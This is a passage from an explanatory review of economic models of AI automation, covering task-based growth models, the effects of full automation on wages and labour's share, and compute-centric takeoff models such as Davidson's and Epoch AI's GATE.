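The automation rates depend on how the language model divided up the work. A list that splits welding into ten tasks and management into one will show more automation than a list that does the opposite. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to measure how much the answers vary, but the draft gives no margin of error.

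The effective productivity of capital fell by 1.0 percent a year in private business, although machines obviously got better. This is evidence for widespread automation that does not depend on the language model. In the task model, productivity can fall this way because automation spreads capital over more tasks, leaving less for each one.

### Freezing automation in 1950

The switch from people to machines adds nothing to TFP by itself. The 87 percent figure instead measures how much slower TFP would have grown if machines had improved just as fast but firms could use them only for the tasks already automated in 1950.

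The loss is large because of weak links. As machines improve at a fixed set of tasks, those tasks get cheaper and make up a shrinking share of total cost. Capital's share of income was 42 percent in 2023, but it would have fallen to almost zero if automation had been frozen. Machines' faster improvement would then have applied to almost none of the economy's costs, and average annual TFP growth would have been about 1 percentage point lower.

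Computers, motor vehicles, retail trade and software lost less than private business mainly because their freeze starts in 1987, so the losses had less time to build up. Agriculture's freeze starts in 1950, but its loss is smaller because capital earns much more of its income (66 percent in 2021), so capital's share would not have fallen as close to zero. The machines' lead is also smallest in agriculture. The calculation assumes that inventors would have kept improving machines at the same speed even though nobody could put them to new uses. In practice, they would probably have worked on something else.

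The results depend on σ. A higher σ gives automation more credit, because concentrating workers on fewer tasks then does more for productivity.

| Private business | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead (points per year, at least) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| TFP growth lost by freezing automation (at least) | 57% | 87% | 134% |

A loss of more than 100 percent means TFP would have fallen. Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, to 0.3. Published estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour range from about 0.3 to 0.7, but they include the effect of firms moving tasks from people to machines, so σ should be lower.

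The automation rate matters even more. If the true rate was half of the language model's estimate, the machines' lead shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1 in private business and becomes negative in software. The lower bound on the loss from freezing automation would then be close to zero. A halved rate implies that machines did 64 percent of tasks in 2023 instead of 81 percent, and a language model or a team of historians could easily be wrong by that much. The central finding that most productivity growth came from automation therefore depends on an automation rate that nobody has measured well.

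### Two simulated futures

In the simulations, research improves both machines and workers. When the stock of ideas, A, rises by 1 percent, people get 0.5 percent better at each task and machines get *m* percent better. A constant share of output pays for research. λ is set to 1 and φ to −2, close to the economy-wide estimates in the section on research. Automation raises output, which pays for more research, which improves machines and leads to more automation.

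Jones and Tonetti run the model with two values of *m*. A value of 4.1 means that AI continues past patterns, with machines improving as they did in private business as a whole. A value of 10 means that machines in every industry improve as fast as those in the computer industry did. Each run covers the three long-run cases described earlier. In the case where some work always stays human, people keep 3 percent of tasks.

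If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only about 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, incomes are 13 percent higher than they would be if growth stayed at 2 percent.

Even this small acceleration does not come entirely from automation. Jones and Tonetti chose the 0.5 percent improvement in workers by introspection, and they add an unexplained drag of 0.6 percent a year to match the baseline of −0.1 percent. In the simulation, they let the drag fade slowly to zero, which alone would eventually add 0.6 percentage points to growth, slightly more than the whole increase in growth by 2075.

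If all machines improve as computers did, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, when incomes are about 2.4 times as high as on the old trend. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always keep some essential tasks. If they do, growth still rises very high before falling back towards the rate at which people improve.

The simulation of this second future starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, a jump the American economy has not made, so its dates no longer hold. It makes more sense to count from whenever machines everywhere start improving as fast as computers. Growth then reaches 6 percent after 10 years and nearly 10 percent after 20, and explodes in less than 40. If machines began improving that fast in 2027, growth would approach 10 percent around 2047.

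### The measure of increasing returns

The two futures differ so much because of the strength of the feedback loop. If output grows by 1 percent, so does research spending, but A eventually rises by only a third of a percent because ideas get harder to find. With *m* at 4.1, this makes people 0.17 percent better at their tasks and machines 1.38 percent better.

The effect of the machines' improvement on output per person equals that improvement multiplied by capital's share of income divided by labour's share. Dividing by labour's share accounts for reinvestment, as in the earlier formula for fixed land. Capital's share settles at about 36 percent in the model, so the factor is about 0.57. Output per person therefore rises by 0.17 + 0.57 × 1.38, or 0.95 percent, which is slightly less than the growth that went into the loop.

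In general, with κ for capital's long-run share, the degree of increasing returns is

D = λ/(1−φ) · [0.5 + m·κ/(1−κ)]

D is 0.95 if AI continues past patterns and 2.06 if all machines improve as computers did. Growth explodes if D is above one. If D is below one, income per person eventually grows at a steady rate:

long-run growth = D/(1−D) · (population growth)

With population growth of 1 percent a year, a D of 0.95 gives long-run growth of 19 percent a year. Growth in this supposedly ordinary future rises toward that rate so slowly that most of the increase comes after 2075. The result also depends heavily on population growth, without which the formula would give long-run growth of zero.

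Jones and Tonetti also give an approximation that links D to the historical data:

D ≈ [0.5% + x/(1−σ)] / (growth of total output)

The table applies it with total output growing by 3 percent a year.

| Remaining human tasks automated per year | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85% (half the estimate) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 1.7% (private business) | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 4% (computers) | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

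At σ = 0.3, an automation rate of 1.75 percent would put D at the threshold, and the estimate for private business is 1.7 percent. The data are much too rough to show which side of the threshold the economy is on. At the computer industry's rate, D is well above one for every σ in the table.

Over the next few decades, though, the speed of automation matters more than whether the threshold is crossed. In slides from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti used σ = 0.5 and found that D was 1.40 if past patterns continued, so growth exploded. Yet projected output in 2060 was only 19 percent above the old trend, compared with 13 percent in the March draft, where D is below one. Under a simplified equation in the slides, income would become infinite in 178 years.

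The numbers have kept changing since March. In slides from May, Jones showed growth of 13 percent at the point where the fast simulation had earlier reached 9.6 percent. Jones and Tonetti released another version in November through the National Bureau of Economic Research. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, finds that if machines become ten times as productive at tasks worth 1 percent of GDP, output rises by less than 1 percent, but if they become a tenth as productive, output immediately falls by 68 percent.

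The weak-link formula gives the 68 percent fall at σ = 0.2, assuming nobody has had time to move workers or machines to the failing tasks. At σ = 0.3, the fall would be 39 percent. Bayesian Investor also gives σ as 0.2, so Jones and Tonetti appear to have lowered it again. With everything else unchanged, the lower σ would reduce D for private business to about 0.9.

### Faster automation than any on record

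Both simulations base the pace of automation on history, and the main objection is that AI may automate work faster than any industry has before. While capital's share of income is stable, income per person grows each year by roughly 0.5 percent plus x/(1−σ), where x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that firms automate that year. At σ = 0.3, growth of 10 percent a year requires firms to automate 6.7 percent of those tasks every year. Growth of 30 percent requires them to automate 21 percent, which is five times the computer industry's historical rate.

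Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects automation to proceed at least that fast. Earlier machines each did one kind of job, so each new task needed its own invention, and a long tail of awkward tasks remained for people. McCluskey argues that this changed about a decade ago, when AI systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another. The change would hardly show in Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023.

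Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may keep for decades, including calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and negotiating a delicate business deal. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires, and that robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person at around the same time. Growth would then be limited by other weak links, such as energy, rather than by the difficulty of replacing human labour.

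The argument is strongest for work on a computer, where AI has been completing longer and longer tasks. McCluskey assumes that the same trend applies to physical work, where the evidence is much weaker. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles. Robots also have to be built. In the simpler task model described earlier, with a 20 percent saving rate, machines became the scarce input once firms automated more than 7.5 percent of the remaining tasks a year. Very fast automation would therefore need machines that are cheap or improve quickly.

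Moll and Imas consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. If income per person grew that fast, the same formula implies that firms would automate about 2.5 to 3.2 percent of the remaining tasks a year. This rate is well above the average since 1950 but below the rate in computers.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) questions the model's structure as well as its speed. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task by the same percentage, but companies have strong reasons to direct research at the tasks that hold them back. This is a fair point about the future, but companies had the same incentive in the past, so the measured automation rate already includes some of its effect.

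Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment in AI. The model already has capital that replaces people, so digital workers would change the results only if they improved faster than other machines or could do tasks that other machines cannot. A third suggestion is that AI could raise λ and φ by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. Since D is proportional to λ/(1−φ), increasing λ from 1 to 1.1 would raise the private business figure from 0.95 to above one.

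The model also has only one stock of ideas, and research spending rises only when total output does. It therefore cannot represent the software loop described in the previous section, in which AI speeds up its own development before the rest of the economy grows.

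## What happens to wages and labour's share of income

Jones and Tonetti's projections are for income per person, which includes what people earn from owning machines. Wages can take a different path. The average wage, w, is output per worker times the labour share:

w = (Y/L) · (labour share)

If the labour share drops from 60 percent to 6 percent while output per worker rises twentyfold, the average wage doubles. If output per worker rises only fivefold, the wage halves.

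If the earlier production function has σ = 2 between machines and workers, a weight of one third on machines and a constant workforce, going from 1 machine to 100 multiplies output by 16. Labour's share falls from 67 to 17 percent, but wages quadruple. With 10,000 machines, labour's share is 2 percent and wages are 34 times as high as at the start. Wages here are proportional to Y^(1/σ), so at σ = 2 they grow half as fast as output. If machines and workers are perfect substitutes, extra machines no longer raise wages at all. In the formula Y = a·K + b·L, the wage is b, the output that one more worker adds, so wages change only if b changes.

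### Why better machines usually raise wages

Past inventions also replaced workers at particular tasks, yet average wages rose. *Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2017) gives conditions under which new technology must raise average wages. The most important is that capital is in perfectly elastic supply, meaning that savers will provide any amount of it at a constant interest rate.

A new machine can raise wages while lowering labour's share of income. Suppose making $100 of goods takes two hours of work and the use of $400 of capital for a year. Capital costs 10 percent a year in interest and wear, or $40, which leaves $60 for the workers, or $30 an hour. A new machine cuts the work to one hour but requires $600 of capital. At the old wage the goods would now cost only $90 to make, so firms buy the machine and compete for workers until the cost is back at $100. Capital now costs $60,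 which leaves $40 for the one hour of work. The wage has risen by a third, while labour's share has fallen from 60 to 40 percent.

In the general proof, too, workers receive whatever is left after capital has earned its required return. Better technology gets more output from the same inputs, and if capital's price stays constant, the gain goes to labour. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) traces the argument to a 1965 book by the economist Herbert Simon.

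Caselli and Manning also assume competitive markets and constant returns to scale, so that doubling all inputs doubles output. If there are several kinds of worker, the average wage is sure to rise only if investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Data for recent decades mostly show their relative price falling. Even if the average wage rises, the gains could go to a minority while most workers lose. Everyone gains if people can move freely between occupations, which is more realistic over a generation than over a few years.

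Explosive growth would probably break the condition on interest rates, because savers require a higher return when consumption grows faster, as in the earlier saving formula. In the example, if savers provided the extra capital only at a higher return, firms could bid its cost up to 12.5 percent, and the wage would fall to $25. Caselli and Manning see no clear reason why technology should raise interest rates, but they compare economies that have stopped growing, where this effect is absent. They also set aside the case of robots identical to people, where labour would no longer limit production.

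### A race between automation and saving

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) let the return on capital change and let households choose how much to save. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do every task people can. They rank tasks by complexity, measured by how much computing a machine needs for each. Walking over uneven ground needs far more than adding up a spreadsheet, in line with Moravec's paradox. At any time machines can do all tasks below some level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially as computing improves.

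The tasks combine as in the formula of Aghion and colleagues, with σ at 0.5. As in Acemoglu and Restrepo, automating a task raises wages through the productivity effect and lowers them through the displacement effect. Automation also spreads machines over more tasks, so each additional machine earns more. People then save more, and the new capital pushes wages up again. Wages rise or fall depending on whether capital accumulates fast enough to keep up with automation.

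If automation gets far enough ahead of capital accumulation, each automated task has no more capital than each human task has labour. Some people then return to automated tasks and earn the same as a machine. In Korinek and Suh's calibration, that wage is 0.5, compared with 1.4 at the start. The table shows wages under two extreme assumptions about saving, calculated from their starting values.

| Tasks automated | Wage with no new capital | Wage if saving keeps the return on capital at 16% | Capital this requires |
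|---|---|---|---|
| 61% (start) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| 70% | 1.2 | 2.0 | 8.3 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 3.7 | 19 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 12 | 78 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | no limit |

Korinek and Suh prove that wages stay between what they would be with no new capital and what they would be if capital adjusted immediately, however patient households are. The gap between these bounds is very wide at 90 percent automation and zero at 100 percent. Once machines can do everything, each machine adds 0.5 units of output a year, however many there are, so no amount of saving can keep the return on capital at 16 percent. Wages can therefore fall without contradicting Caselli and Manning.

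### Is there a limit to the complexity of human work?

Automation reaches 100 percent only if human tasks have a maximum complexity. The brain performs a finite amount of computation, which suggests that they do. But people could still do some tasks, for instance because society doesn't allow machines to do them. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. Their two dates for AGI come from a 2023 estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that it was 5 to 20 years away.

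| Scenario | Human tasks | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year, never reach zero | Rise by about 2% a year, nearly as fast as output |
| AGI in 20 years | Reach zero in year 20 | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in 5 years | Reach zero in year 5 | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Shrink quickly at first, then slowly | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

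In both AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18 percent a year while wages stay flat. In the burst scenario, wages collapse at first because automation advances faster than saving can add capital. They recover once capital catches up and the tasks that machines still can't do make labour scarce again. A collapse in wages would therefore not prove that full automation had arrived or was imminent.

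Even if there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, wages can fall if firms automate the remaining tasks too fast. Let x be the percentage of remaining human tasks that firms automate each year. In Korinek and Suh's calibration, long-run wage growth is 2x percent when x is below 9, so faster automation raises wage growth. Between 9 and 18, capital is the scarce input and wage growth is 2·(18 − x) percent. At x = 15, wages grow by 6 percent a year while output grows by 18, so labour's share tends to zero. (The 2024 paper gives the limit as one, but its growth rates imply zero.) Above 18, wages fall to what a machine earns and stay there. Jones and Tonetti estimate x at 1.7 for American business since 1950, far below the 9 at which faster automation starts to slow wage growth.

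How far wages fall is much less certain than whether they fall. In a 2025 forum post, Trammell objects that data from today's economy cannot determine the wage after full automation. At σ = 0.5, doubling both labour's productivity and its weight in the production function leaves today's output unchanged, but quadruples the wage once σ is infinite. Applied to the United States, Korinek and Suh's numbers amount to assuming that about $80,000 of capital can do everything a worker does. If replacing a worker took more capital, wages would fall less or not at all.

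Their four scenarios also hold the level of technology, A, constant. When they let automated research raise A, wages start growing again after the collapse, because a worker always adds at least A to output.

### Wages tied to the cost of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives the wage from the cost of the computing power that could replace a person. He divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Output cannot grow without limit unless bottleneck work also expands or becomes ever more valuable. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and doing science. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. It might include crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of academic economists.

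Restrepo assumes that AI can do any kind of work with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. The economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, because leaving any of it to a fixed number of people would hold back the rest of the economy. People may still do some of this work alongside AI, and some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

Output is then proportional to the total supply of computing, counting each worker as the amount of computing needed to replace them. Workers earn what the computing they save would have produced. Supplementary work can pay less than this but not more, because firms would automate any work that paid more. This cap need not be low, as Trammell points out: if one kilowatt-hour of electricity could do a day's work, it would produce valuable goods, and its owner could charge a lot for it.

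Labour's share of income equals people's share of this combined computing supply, or less if some work is supplementary. Restrepo's figures for the human brain range from 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second, so 8 billion people together supply roughly 10^25 to 10^28. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) cites an estimate of about 10^22 for all AI computing in 2025, so people still supply nearly all of the total. If AI used computing as efficiently as the brain and capacity kept doubling every ten months, machines would match people's supply after 8 to 16 years, and labour's share would then be about half.

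Restrepo also proves that total wages end up no lower than before AGI. If 1 percent of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced goods the old way, they would produce 1 percent of the old wage total, and the rest of the economy would lose what they earn with AGI. If the old wages were higher, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already maximizes output, so wages with AGI must be at least as high as the old ones.

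Restrepo's result is weaker than it sounds, because the economy he starts from has no computing and no other capital. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, their reply to Restrepo, note that today's economy is already partly automated and that moving from there to full automation might not benefit workers. Both points can hold in Korinek and Suh's model, where people who do every task without machines earn 0.5, the same as after full automation. Wages after full automation are then no lower than before any automation, but 64 percent lower than today.

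The path to that point depends on what limits automation. If computing is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing is plentiful and algorithms are the constraint, each breakthrough can allow firms to automate a task immediately. Workers lose their scarcity premium when the last task that only they could do is automated, while those whose tasks are still safe may see large temporary gains.

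Two replies dispute the assumption that machines can do all essential work at an affordable cost. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* assumes that physical tasks can need far more computing than mental ones. People then keep doing the physical bottleneck tasks for a long time, or forever if computing stops growing, and labour's share stays above zero. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will still be needed to check machines' work, set goals and take on legal liability, and that this work will stay scarce. If AI learns to check work as reliably as people do, machines can take over that bottleneck too. People may be needed to take on liability for longer, because that role depends on law rather than ability.

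### How full automation could lower wages

If a million immigrants arrive with the same skills as the existing workforce, and capital grows in proportion, wages stay the same. Trammell and Korinek point out that robots able to do any job would have the same effect under constant returns to scale. Wages fall only if something else changes, which can happen in three ways in their framework.

**Capital can move away from equipping workers.** Suppose some factories run entirely on robots, while people work elsewhere with ordinary equipment. Investors fund workers' equipment only if it earns as much as a robot would. With α at one third, doubling the output of a robot-only factory cuts the equipment per worker by 65 percent and the wage by 29 percent. Trammell and Korinek call such technology labour-depleting because it has the same effect as making workers less productive. Wages rise only if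 labour's own productivity grows more than half as fast as the robot-only factories' productivity.

**Technical progress can favour robots.** When robots and people work in the same production process, as in the earlier formula for the price at which robots are worth buying, the wage is proportional to TFP times the price of a robot raised to the power α. Wages therefore fall if the price of robots falls more than three times as fast as TFP grows. With the American figures used earlier, average annual pay is about $117,000 at the threshold price of $850,000 per robot. It would be $57,000 at $100,000 per robot and $38,000 at $30,000. TFP growth of 1.33 percent a year would take about 84 years to raise pay from $38,000 back to $117,000, while growth of 10 percent a year would take 12. Progress may well favour robots, since Trammell and Korinek expect firms to concentrate on improving machines.

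**A fixed factor can become scarce.** When land is limited, adding robots leaves less land for each robot and person. If robots are perfect substitutes for people, wages eventually stop growing when technology improves both equally, and wages fall when it improves only machines. With imperfect substitutes, wages rise even when only machines improve, as long as the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is below one divided by land's share of income. If land's share is 5 percent, the limit is 20, so only nearly perfect substitutes would push wages down. If the share is 30 percent, the limit is 3.3.

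Korinek and Suh's simulation is more pessimistic. When they give a fixed factor 10 percent of income, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after 25. They hold general technology constant, which makes the fixed factor hold wages back much sooner. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that if land or other capital becomes scarce relative to AI workers, wages could fall to the cost of running an AI, which is probably less than a person needs to survive. Epoch AI thinks technological progress could prevent this for a time, but expects progress to slow in the long run.

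Natural resources earn a small share of income, which makes this outcome unlikely, at least in the early stages. Who gains or loses would also depend on who owns the land. Restrepo notes that total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, so people who earned both wages and income from these resources could gain even while their wages fell.

### Demand for human-made services

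All of this changes if people want some things specifically because a human provides them, since no amount of computing can then replace the worker. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle is part of what the audience pays for. Trammell and Korinek list childcare, the arts and religious services as other possible examples. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, predicts that as AI makes ordinary goods cheap, jobs and spending will move to this "relational sector", just as workers once moved from farms to factories and offices.

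The effect on wages again depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between human services and everything else. If σ is one and people always spend 20 percent of their income on human services, labour's share never falls below 20 percent. A tenfold rise in output per worker would then more than triple wages, even if labour's share fell from 60 percent to 20 percent. If σ is two, labour's share tends to zero, but wages still grow half as fast as output. If σ is below one, human services take up a growing share of spending, as in Baumol's cost disease, which keeps labour's share high but also rules out sustained explosive growth. At σ = 0.5, services that account for 20 percent of spending today would cap output at five times its present level, unless displaced workers moved into those services.

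Some evidence suggests that people value things less when AI makes them. JBizNews' *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason* describes experiments in which people would pay roughly twice as much for the same good after learning that some others would not be allowed to buy it. This premium was much smaller when AI was involved in making the product, because people saw such goods as easy to copy. But the experiments measure a taste for exclusivity, and they can't show how people would divide their spending if they were ten times richer. Thompson and colleagues cite stronger evidence that spending shifts towards health care, education and entertainment as incomes rise. But although people mostly provide these services today, buyers may care more about the result than about who delivers it.

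Restrepo doubts that the human touch is irreplaceable. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the world's best therapists, was always available and never got tired. Machines may also become hard to tell apart from people. Korinek and Suh mention robot priests and add that human judges could become hard to justify if AI judges were demonstrably fairer.

Governments could reserve jobs for people by law. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, slowing automation from about year 14 keeps wages growing instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it loses almost all of what it could have produced.

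Trammell and Korinek also note that total spending on horses has not approached zero, even though cars replaced them for most purposes, because people still like to ride and race them. But as Simon observed, the supply of horses fell soon after the demand for them did. The human workforce would not shrink in the same way, so the same spending would have to support far more workers.

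## Models that start from computing power

Most of the models described so far take the speed of automation as given, while compute-centric models derive it from investment. People spend money on chips and on research into better algorithms, the extra computing power is used to train more capable AI, the AI automates more tasks, and the higher output pays for more chips.

### Davidson's model

Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) presents a draft report, written for Open Philanthropy, on how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them.

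The model measures AI development in effective compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with half the operations, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

The answer depends first on the requirement for full automation, which is the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task. Davidson considered a value of about 10^36 operations, based on Cotra's earlier comparison of AI with the human brain. The answer also depends on the gap, which is how many times more effective compute this takes than training AI that can do 20 percent of the tasks. If the gap is 10,000-fold and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the transition from 20 percent to full automation takes four years. A higher requirement makes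 the transition start later, and a wider gap makes it take longer.

Effective compute would probably grow faster along the way, because AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work attracts investment and helps with research on chips and software. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that Davidson expected the transition to take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI following within a year. These estimates are for what AI could do, and firms might take longer to use it.

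### How GATE turns money into computing power

The research organisation Epoch AI programmed Davidson's model and later built a larger one called GATE (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, *GATE*, 2025). GATE's three modules cover computing power, automation and the wider economy.

In the first module, money can buy more chips, research into better chips, or research into better software. Better software makes every existing chip more productive, while better chip designs help only the chips built afterward. About 30 percent of the stock of computing power wears out each year.

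Both kinds of research follow the idea production function, with spending as the research input R. Epoch AI's documentation sets the return to research, λ/(1−φ), at 5.2 for chips and 1.25 for software. But λ is only 0.14, so doubling research spending speeds up progress by 10 percent at first. Progress also slows as technology approaches assumed limits. Software can become at most 10,000 times as efficient as at the start of 2025, and once it is 100 times as efficient, it improves half as fast as it would without the limit.

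Expanding the supply of chips quickly is expensive because chip factories take years to build. With the default settings, doubling the number of chips in a year makes the new ones cost ten times their normal price.

### From computing power to tasks

The second module converts effective compute, C, into the fraction of tasks that AI can do, β. AI can do about 10 percent of tasks at the start, and this stays constant until C reaches a threshold, C₀. Between C₀ and the requirement for full automation, C₁,

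β = 0.1 + 0.9 · (log C − log C₀)/(log C₁ − log C₀)

By default, C₁ is 10^36.5 operations and C₀ is about 10^30.6. Between these values, every tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 percentage points to β. AI can also make up for a smaller training run by working longer on each task. Up to a limit, a hundredfold increase in running time has about the same effect as a tenfold increase in training.

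An AI that can do a task still needs chips to run on. Matching one human worker takes 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task and 10^24 for the hardest. The 10^28 operations a year that Epoch AI assumes were available in 2025 would support only 10,000 AI workers on the hardest task. The planner has to divide computing power between training better AI and running more copies of it.

### The economy and the choice to invest

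The third module uses the task formula with σ at about 0.61, so tasks that AI can't do yet are weak links. By default, people can move freely to those tasks. A Cobb-Douglas production function with α at 0.35 then combines the work of people and AI with ordinary capital to produce output. Total factor productivity is constant, so AI raises output only by adding workers.

An imaginary planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research in the way that is best for a typical household over its lifetime. By default, the planner knows that every task can be automated and how much computing power that will take. The planner therefore invests heavily years before AI produces much.

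With the model's default settings, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth can exceed 20 percent when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, and passes 30 percent when AI can do roughly 50 to 70 percent of them.

Growth can be this fast so early because it depends on how quickly AI takes over tasks rather than on how many it has already taken over. By the earlier formula θ/(1−σ), growth of 20 percent a year requires AI to take over about 8 percent of the remaining human tasks a year if ordinary capital keeps pace with output, or 12 percent if capital doesn't grow. Those rates are about five to seven times Jones and Tonetti's estimate of the automation rate for American business since 1950. GATE and their slower simulation both include weak links and differ mainly in the speed of automation.

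The planner's investment is even harder to believe than the growth rate. The planner invests $25 trillion in 2025, about 80 times the default value for actual spending on chips and research at the start of the simulation. Potlogea and Ho point out that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so bringing full automation forward would be worth an enormous investment. They see the gap between the planner's investment and actual spending as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The gap is at least as much a reason to doubt GATE's dates, since investment drives everything else in the model.

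### Three optional frictions

Users can switch on three frictions that slow growth. The first assumes that developers capture only part of the benefits of their research and so do less of it. The second makes investors unsure how much AI can ever automate. The third prevents people from changing tasks when AI takes over theirs.

Potlogea and Ho combined all three frictions and assumed that investors initially see a 50 percent chance that AI will never do more than 30 percent of tasks. In their model, growth was still 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it exceeded 30 percent around full automation. The first two frictions together reduced initial AI investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output.

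If AI workers are plentiful, the third friction, which stops people from changing tasks, multiplies the growth from a given pace of automation by σ, cutting it by about 40 percent. That makes a large difference to living standards but does little to prevent explosive growth if automation is fast enough. The second friction tests only the effect of investors' doubt, because in this run AI always turns out to be able to do everything.

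Potlogea and Ho call GATE's default path "far too aggressive to be plausible" and consider 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which introduced the model, recommends using it for general patterns rather than precise predictions. In the model, software does physical work without robots. The model also leaves out regulation, competition between AI companies and shortages of training data. Other omissions, above all research outside computing, make growth too slow. Potlogea and Ho conclude that it is unjustified to be nearly certain either that explosive growth will happen or that it won't.

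### Moving the requirement for full automation

Epoch AI considers requirements from 10^33 to 10^41 operations, a hundred-million-fold range. A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. It assumes that the largest training run uses 5 × 10^25 operations at the start of 2025, that this number grows tenfold every two years, and that software efficiency grows by 70 percent a year, GATE's initial rate. Together, these make effective compute grow about 5.4-fold a year. As in GATE's default settings, the range between C₀ and C₁ covers 55 percent of the distance from the starting point to full automation, measured in powers of ten. The calculation leaves out the planner's extra investment, the limits on technology and the option of running AI for longer.

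| Operations needed for full automation | Years until AI takes over more tasks | Years until AI can do 30% of tasks | Years until AI can do all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 10^36.5 (default) | 6.7 | 8.5 | 15 |
| 10^41 | 9.4 | 12 | 21 |

In every row, AI takes over tasks fast enough at the 30 percent mark for growth of roughly 20 percent a year or more. As the requirement rises across the range, the date of that mark moves from late 2030 to the start of 2037, and the date of full automation moves from about 2035 to late 2045. Each tenfold increase in the requirement delays full automation by 16 months.

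The requirement therefore affects when fast growth happens much more than whether it does. Only an assumption that humans keep doing some tasks, or that technology reaches its limits first, could prevent full automation. GATE's default run reaches fast growth years earlier than the table shows, mainly because its planner spends so much on chips.

### Newer evidence on software and training compute

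These dates also depend on how fast software improves. In Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed AI models and benchmarks on a single scale, which let them compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmarks. They then used data on training compute to separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better software, and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

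If software efficiency grew sixfold a year instead of by 70 percent, the default case in the table would reach the 30 percent mark after 4.8 years instead of 8.5. Full automation would take 8.5 years instead of 15, but software would have to become nearly four million times as efficient, far beyond GATE's default limit of 10,000. That limit is a guess, and Epoch AI considers anything from 100 to 10^12 possible. Epoch AI deliberately chose a growth rate below the benchmark estimates because AI probably improves faster on benchmarks than across all the work in an economy.

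Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability and that public estimates of the company's training compute have typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. That is less than twice GATE's figure for the largest training run at the start of 2025. If the largest run had grown tenfold every two years from GATE's figure, it would have exceeded 4 × 10^26 operations by December 2026. Kaplan's figure doesn't cover every Claude model, so some may have used that much.

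If outsiders overestimate training compute more for recent models than for older ones, they attribute too much of recent progress to larger training runs. Software efficiency would then be growing faster than Ho and colleagues estimate. If outsiders overestimate compute by the same factor every year, the estimated growth rate doesn't change.

Kaplan's evidence is compatible with GATE's link between effective compute and tasks, since better software also raises effective compute. But it suggests a weaker link between buying chips and training more capable AI. Chips may matter more for research, where Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource". In GATE, software research costs money but uses no chips. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses an equation in which doubling the computing power available for experiments speeds up software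 progress by 37 percent. A version of GATE that included this effect would have to divide its chips among training, running AI and research.

Effective compute also treats software and training compute as independent, although some algorithms help more in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. Some of the measured software progress would then disappear if training runs stopped growing. Davidson expects this effect to be small because of how AI companies probably measure progress, but the companies have not published the data needed to check this.

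### A simulation without chips

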